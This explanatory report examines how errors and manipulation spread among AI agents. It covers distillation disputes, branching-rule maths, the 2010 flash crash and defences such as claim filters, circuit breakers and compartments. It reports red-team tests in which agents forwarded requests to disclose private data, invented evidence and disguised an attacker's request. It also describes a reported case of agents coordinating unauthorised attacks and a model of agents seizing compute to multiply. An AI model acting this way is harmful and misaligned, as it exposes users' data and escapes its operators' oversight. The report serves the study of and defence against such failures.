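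*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that pools people's beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This is another argument for specialised models, and it does not depend on the models making different errors.

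### Chinese developers and American teachers

A model's dependence on its teacher is a bottom-up effect, like a herbivore's dependence on grass. The main dispute about this dependence involves six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which three US security agencies accused on September 8, 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

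In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. All of them have an interest in the answer, since American officials want support for restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their own research.

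In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At a thousand tokens each, those exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. But 16 million exchanges is a lot of data for the later stages of training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distill its R1 model into six smaller ones. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so the companies probably differed widely in how much they depended on Claude.

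DeepSeek's work on R1 also shows how much a good teacher can help. The company took a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and trained one copy by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and another to imitate R1's written solutions. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6 percent. Both teacher and student were Chinese, so the comparison does not measure reliance on American models, but it makes the American official's claim more plausible. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

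### A faulty teacher and a lost one

Suppose a teacher model gives a certain wrong answer 10 percent of the time and supplies 30 percent of a student's examples on that subject. If the other examples are correct and the student reproduces the mix, it will give the wrong answer 3 percent of the time. One such student is less of a problem than its teacher, but if six companies use the same teacher, all six of their models will make the same mistake, and a customer who compares two of them may not notice. Students may also pick up traits that don't show in the teacher's text, though less readily when the two models come from different families.

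Fixing a teacher model does not fix the models already trained on its outputs. Stanford trained Alpaca on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but Alpaca's training examples are still available. Volunteers who cleaned the dataset estimated that about 80 percent of its mathematics problems had wrong answers. A developer who downloads the original version can still train those errors into a new model.

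The same persistence protects students when a teacher becomes unavailable. A trained model keeps its weights and its developer keeps the examples already collected, whereas herbivores starve without grass. Losing access therefore slows the student's progress instead of reducing its ability. If a student normally stays three months behind its teacher and gets 30 percent of its progress from distillation, losing access would put it another 0.3 months behind each month, or 6.6 months behind after a year. If distillation supplied only 5 percent, it would be 3.6 months behind after a year.

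A complete loss of access would thus help settle the dispute that Reuters reported, but nobody has observed one. OpenAI blocked its programming interface in China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, but Chinese models kept improving. This is weak evidence that they didn't need the teachers, because the fraudulent accounts suggest that developers still had access. Developers could also switch to another American model, or to one of the strong Chinese models with public weights. Like a herbivore that can eat several plants, a student with several possible teachers is in serious trouble only if all of them fail together.

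Distillation may also reduce the supply of new teacher models. A company that distils a rival's model can sell similar answers at a lower price and take some of the customers whose payments would have funded the rival's next model. Chatbots similarly reduce posting on Stack Overflow, which they learn from. Laboratories that lose revenue to distillation might invest less in new models, or they might invest more to stay ahead. American companies have reason to stress this risk, and nobody has yet measured how much revenue they have lost in this way.

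## Errors that spread between running AI agents

A mistake can spread between running AI agents within seconds, without any training. For example, a research agent misreads a date, a planning agent builds a schedule around the wrong date, and a third agent books flights to match. Whether such an error spreads depends mainly on how many others each affected agent passes its output to and how often those agents accept it.

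### The branching rule

Suppose an agent that has accepted a false claim sends it to k others, and each of them accepts it and passes it on with probability q. One affected agent then produces kq more on average, those produce (kq)², and so on. If kq is below 1, the error dies out, and the average number of agents affected, including the first, is

1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1/(1 − kq)

With k = 20 and q = 0.04, kq is 0.8 and the error affects 5 agents on average. With q = 0.049, the average is 50. With q = 0.06, kq is 1.2 and the sum has no limit, so the error can keep spreading until no unaffected agents are left.

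Even above the threshold, many errors die out by chance. The probability x that this happens satisfies

x = (1 − q + qx)^k

which gives about 0.67 for k = 20 and q = 0.06. Two errors in three therefore disappear on their own, although the third can spread widely. In a large population that mixes at random, it would reach about 31 percent of the agents.

The average number of contacts can be misleading when some agents have many more contacts than others. If agents can accept an error again after dropping it, a better value for k is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, much as eigenvalues determine stability in May's criterion. For example, if a supervisor exchanges messages with 25 workers who never contact each other, the average agent has fewer than two contacts, but the largest eigenvalue is 5.

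### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented cascade among automated systems happened in American financial markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

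High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They then began trading contracts with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands m more times within a minute, each sale would lead to 0.09 × (1 + m) further sales, and the selling would sustain itself once m exceeded about 10.

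By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen below 1 percent of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and they had nearly recovered by 3:08. Some shares and funds fell much further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. The Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported.

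Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every E-mini trade that day. High-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency programs thus contributed to the crash while behaving as they usually did. This finding supports the official account but does not independently confirm it, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the same research.

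Critics have disputed the fund's role. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders designed to trade immediately, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half its orders were of that kind. They suggested that the usual link between E-mini prices and those of a separate fund tracking the same index may have broken down. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but this does not show that they were the main cause.

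In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013 limits on how far a share's price can move at any moment replaced this rule. Regulators also tightened the thresholds for halting the whole market. All trading now pauses if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day.

The crash shows how quickly programs can together produce a result nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about how false claims spread among AI agents, because the trading programs reacted to prices and volumes, not to claims in one another's messages.

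### Banks, food webs and shared losses

In January 2011 Robert May returned to the question of stability with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. Their Nature article, *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, compared networks of banks that lend to each other with food webs. A failed bank cannot repay its loans, so its creditors lose money. If a creditor's loss exceeds its capital, the money it has to absorb losses, it fails too.

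Whether extra links help depends on the size of the loss. Suppose each creditor has capital of 4.

| Total loss | Shared by 2 creditors | Shared by 4 creditors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Each loses 6 and both fail | Each loses 3 and none fails |
| 20 | Each loses 10 and both fail | Each loses 5 and all four fail |

Every creditor survives when the smaller loss is shared more widely, but sharing the larger loss more widely doubles the number of failures. A bank that has seen only small losses may therefore wrongly conclude that more links always make it safer.

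Haldane and May also argued that banks had reduced their individual risks by spreading their investments, but had ended up holding similar assets. This made the banking system closer to a monoculture than one could tell from any single bank's accounts. They recommended larger capital reserves, especially for the largest and best-connected banks, and dividing the system into modules to contain failures. They were cautious about the comparison with nature, because the food webs that exist today have survived long selection, whereas governments rescue large banks that would otherwise fail.

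Unlike a financial loss, which shrinks for each party when more parties share it, a false claim does not have half the effect on each recipient when it is sent to four agents instead of two. Extra links between agents may therefore spread errors without weakening them. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyses two cases. If every link carries the same amount of influence, adding links makes it easier for an error to grow. If each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its contacts, as it might under a limit on messages, adding links does not change the threshold at which errors grow.

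Links also let agents correct each other. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, each of 32 agents is right 65 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. An agent needs to hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right at least 90 percent of the time. When agents accept a third of the false claims they consider and each link carries a fixed influence of 0.12, each error produces an average of 0.64 new errors with 16 contacts per agent and reaches the threshold of 1 with 25. With 16 to 24 contacts, the vote is accurate enough and each error produces fewer than one new error. If agents accept two-thirds of false claims, no number of contacts meets both conditions. Correlated errors between models would make voting less useful and could remove this safe range even for more sceptical agents.

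### Experiments with groups of agents

Niu and colleagues also tested the branching rule on six copies of xAI's Grok 4.3. They gave one copy a false answer to an invented question and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that accepted the error | Share of neighbours | Final share of the other five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
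| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The first two results are averages over 36 tasks. The last column covers the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end. New cases rose with the number of links, as the rule predicts, but the researchers had effectively fixed the one-third rate in advance. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own correct source and for the false report, and two of the six sources scored lower than the false report. The model followed these scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could follow instructions, and provides little evidence of how often agents believe false claims in ordinary use.

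It also shows a limit of the branching rule. With four or five links, kq was above 1, but the error stopped after affecting a third of the other agents because the rest would never accept it. If some agents reliably reject an error, they can contain it even when the average rate suggests it should spread.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular software frameworks for running groups of agents. They put an out-of-date notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually relied on or repeated the notice, even where another agent was assigned to review the work. In chains of agents, the error advanced one step at a time. In groups where most agents could message each other, it reached nearly every agent within three steps.

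How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, where a supervisor coordinated the workers, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7 percent of agents on average. In CrewAI, which has a similar structure, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent. A supervisor can therefore stop its workers' errors from spreading, but it readily spreads its own.

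Xie and colleagues fitted a version of the branching rule to their results. In the decentralised network, an affected agent passed the error to a given neighbour with probability 0.37 per round, while agents dropped it at a rate of only 2.5 percent per round. Under their criterion, an error grows if

0.37 × (largest eigenvalue of the network) > 0.025

that is, if the eigenvalue exceeds 0.07. Two agents that message each other already have an eigenvalue of 1, so rearranging the links could hardly prevent growth at these rates. Better correction would help more. The criterion also misses some failures, because a strictly one-way chain has an eigenvalue of zero but can still carry an error from one end to the other.

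These rates probably overstate the spread of ordinary mistakes, since models are trained to trust their standing instructions. A false claim inserted as a plain message instead reached the final result in at most 12 percent of runs in all but one setting. When the message sounded official or urgent, the claim reached the final result in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. The way a claim is presented can therefore change q more than the choice of framework does.

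Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each working for a person. In one test, a message asked its recipient to disclose private data and pass the request on. It reached all six agents in the group, returned to the first, and circulated for more than twelve minutes until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent forwarded it to one other, so k was 1 and q was effectively 1. At this threshold, an error neither multiplies nor dies out. If each agent had refused one time in ten, the message would have reached only ten recipients on average, counting repeats.

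In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation about another and encouraged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The network also sometimes became more resistant to attacks. After earlier attacks, one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others repeated its language when they refused requests that had previously worked. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of this resistance came from the post, but the episode suggests that caution can spread through the same channels as errors.

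Agents can also fail together without passing errors to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a queue for running jobs. With no other means of coordinating, they wrote programs that submitted requests about 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Screening their messages to each other would not have helped, because the agents were similar and had responded to the same shortage in the same way.

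More capable models may be better at rejecting unreliable sources. Anthropic had models choose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. In another test, groups of four had to combine facts that only some members knew to find the right answer. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for other models, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always succeeded. Anthropic notes that simply making agents more sceptical would reduce failures like those in the first test but worsen those in the second.

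### What stopped the spread

Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict the confirmed ones and returns them to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it also looks up some or all of the uncertain claims. The table compares the filter's results with those of other defences, averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of false message.

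| Defence | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim filter, lightest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim filter, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard that checks message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

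The two guards often prevented the error by stopping the agents from finishing. The claim filter was much better, although its lightest setting protected only 58 percent of LangGraph runs against official-sounding messages. Blocking false claims was essential, since a version that detected them but did not block them left only 3 percent of results free of the error, compared with 2 percent with no defence.

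The researchers also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at the second step, the error had affected one round of work on average, and at the sixth step it had affected 3.9 rounds. These figures measure how much work may need redoing, but they do not show that agents become more resistant to correction, since an error almost inevitably affects more work the later it is corrected.

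### A critical population size

The branching rule assumes that each affected agent is equally effective at spreading an error however many others are affected, but cooperation can make agents more effective in larger groups. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing a toxic form of silver survived longer in groups than alone. This dependence on group size produces the Allee effect, which could also favour popular base models. When the effect is strong, a small population shrinks instead of just growing slowly.

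In October 2026 Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka applied this idea to AI agents that obtain computing power without permission and use it to run more agents. Part of the motivation for *Ecology of AI Agents* was an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. The model's equation is

τ dN/dt = N × [κp(N) − μ]

where N is the number of agents and τ is the average duration of an attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost in the same period. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If agents worked separately, p would not depend on N, and there would be no critical size. With cooperation, the model assumes

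p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate in a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures how much larger groups gain from cooperating. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs a 20 percent success rate to grow. With β = 0.035, the critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population shrink and could wrongly conclude that any number of agents was safe.

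The critical size is extremely sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for one, four and 16 agents writing working exploits for known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers unchanged, the lowest value gives a critical size of about 1,780 and the highest gives 88. Defences also have a large effect. Raising the loss rate by a quarter, so that the agents need a 25 percent success rate, increases the example's critical size from 463 to about 2,930.

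Some of the model's assumptions favour growth. One successful attempt can add new agents in proportion to the whole population. If a success instead made room for a fixed number of agents, a large enough population would shrink because its losses would exceed any possible gain. Computing power also never runs out in the model, and defenders remove the same fraction of a large population as of a small one, although a large one should be easier to notice. When Crawley and Tanaka made coordination harder in large groups, one example population grew only when it had between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

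They describe their work as a toy theory, and nobody has observed a population of agents take off in this way. False beliefs could have a similar threshold if agents accept a claim only after hearing it from several others. One mistaken agent would then have little effect, but a group of them could convince the rest.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when some measurement passes a limit. The five-second pause in 2010 came just before E-mini prices stabilised, which is encouraging but only one event. Later halts had mixed results. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made some funds harder to value because the shares they held had also stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. By then it had closed the market twice, and critics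 blamed it for encouraging investors to sell before the next halt.

The speed at which errors can spread is a good reason to make the halt automatic for AI agents too. If kq is 1.2 and each step takes 30 seconds, the number of new cases per step grows 38-fold in ten minutes, and a person may need longer than that to notice an alarm and find its cause.

Deciding what to measure is difficult. An exchange can monitor prices, but a group of agents has no equivalent measure of how many false claims it has accepted. Limits on messages, actions or spending would catch a flood of requests or a message that circulates endlessly, as action limits did in Microsoft Research's test. They would probably miss a false figure that ten agents copy into their reports.

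If a message can be forwarded for at most five steps, an error affects about ten agents on average when kq = 1.2 and can affect 364 when kq = 3. The limit fails if agents rewrite messages, because rewriting restarts the count. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, an agent rewrote an attacker's request as its own friendly questionnaire, and the recipient could no longer see where the request came from.

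Stopping agents in the middle of a task may do damage, for example if a payment has been sent but not recorded. A useful circuit breaker therefore needs a safe state to return the agents to and an operator with authority over all of them. An exchange has this authority over its own market, but agents from different companies may have no common operator. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) treats agents under a single organisation's governance as a separate case. A shared halt should be easiest to arrange there.

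### Compartments

Separating agents into groups can limit the damage even if errors spread freely within each group. The branching rule then applies to the groups. Suppose an error affects 30 agents in one group, and each has a 2 percent chance of passing it to a new group. The group then infects 0.6 others on average. If each newly affected group passes the error on at the same rate, it reaches an average of 2.5 groups, including the first. Doubling each agent's chance to 4 percent means each group infects 1.2 others on average, and the error can spread through the whole system.

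This benefit differs from the small gain in stability that an analysis like May's predicts for divided communities. Compartments limit how many agents one error reaches, so they can be worthwhile even if every group remains unstable. They work only if the groups are separate in practice, because a shared memory, a common supervisor or a document that every group reads can carry an error across the boundary. Groups that use the same model may also make the same mistake independently.

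Separating agents can deprive them of useful information, but how much this matters depends on the task. Anthropic compared 45 agents that shared a forum with agents that worked alone, all looking for flaws in software. In the code that both sets of agents searched, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. But on the tests with scattered facts, agents could succeed only by sharing what they knew. A reasonable compromise is to let information pass between groups only after checking it against an outside source, such as a database or the original document.

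### Testing at full size

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers test AI systems in isolation even though errors acceptable in one system could compound in a network. Group tests with few trials can also mislead. In the example with k = 20 and q = 0.06, a tester who introduced a single error on five separate occasions would see all five errors die out about 14 percent of the time.

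Measuring k and q separately is often more informative than waiting for a large cascade, and it doesn't require a large population. Testers can use message logs to count how many agents each one contacts (k), and can plant an error and record how often recipients accept it (q). About 1,900 recorded exposures would give a standard error of half a percentage point for a q near 5 percent, enough to distinguish 4 percent from 6 percent fairly reliably.

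It does require q to stay the same as the population grows, and repeated exposure or cooperation can change q. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to certain manipulative messages in a small simulated market, while GPT-5 struggled with messages that spread through a larger network. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison does not show that size made the difference. Running the same model on the same task in groups of increasing size would test whether it does.

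Even a full-size test cannot include every outside agent that a deployed system will meet, and it may cost nearly as much as the deployment. But the current gap between the sizes of tested and deployed groups is wide. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. They propose increasing the numbers gradually. Developers could quadruple the group each time in a closed environment and pause whenever the success rate rose faster than expected from the smaller groups' results.
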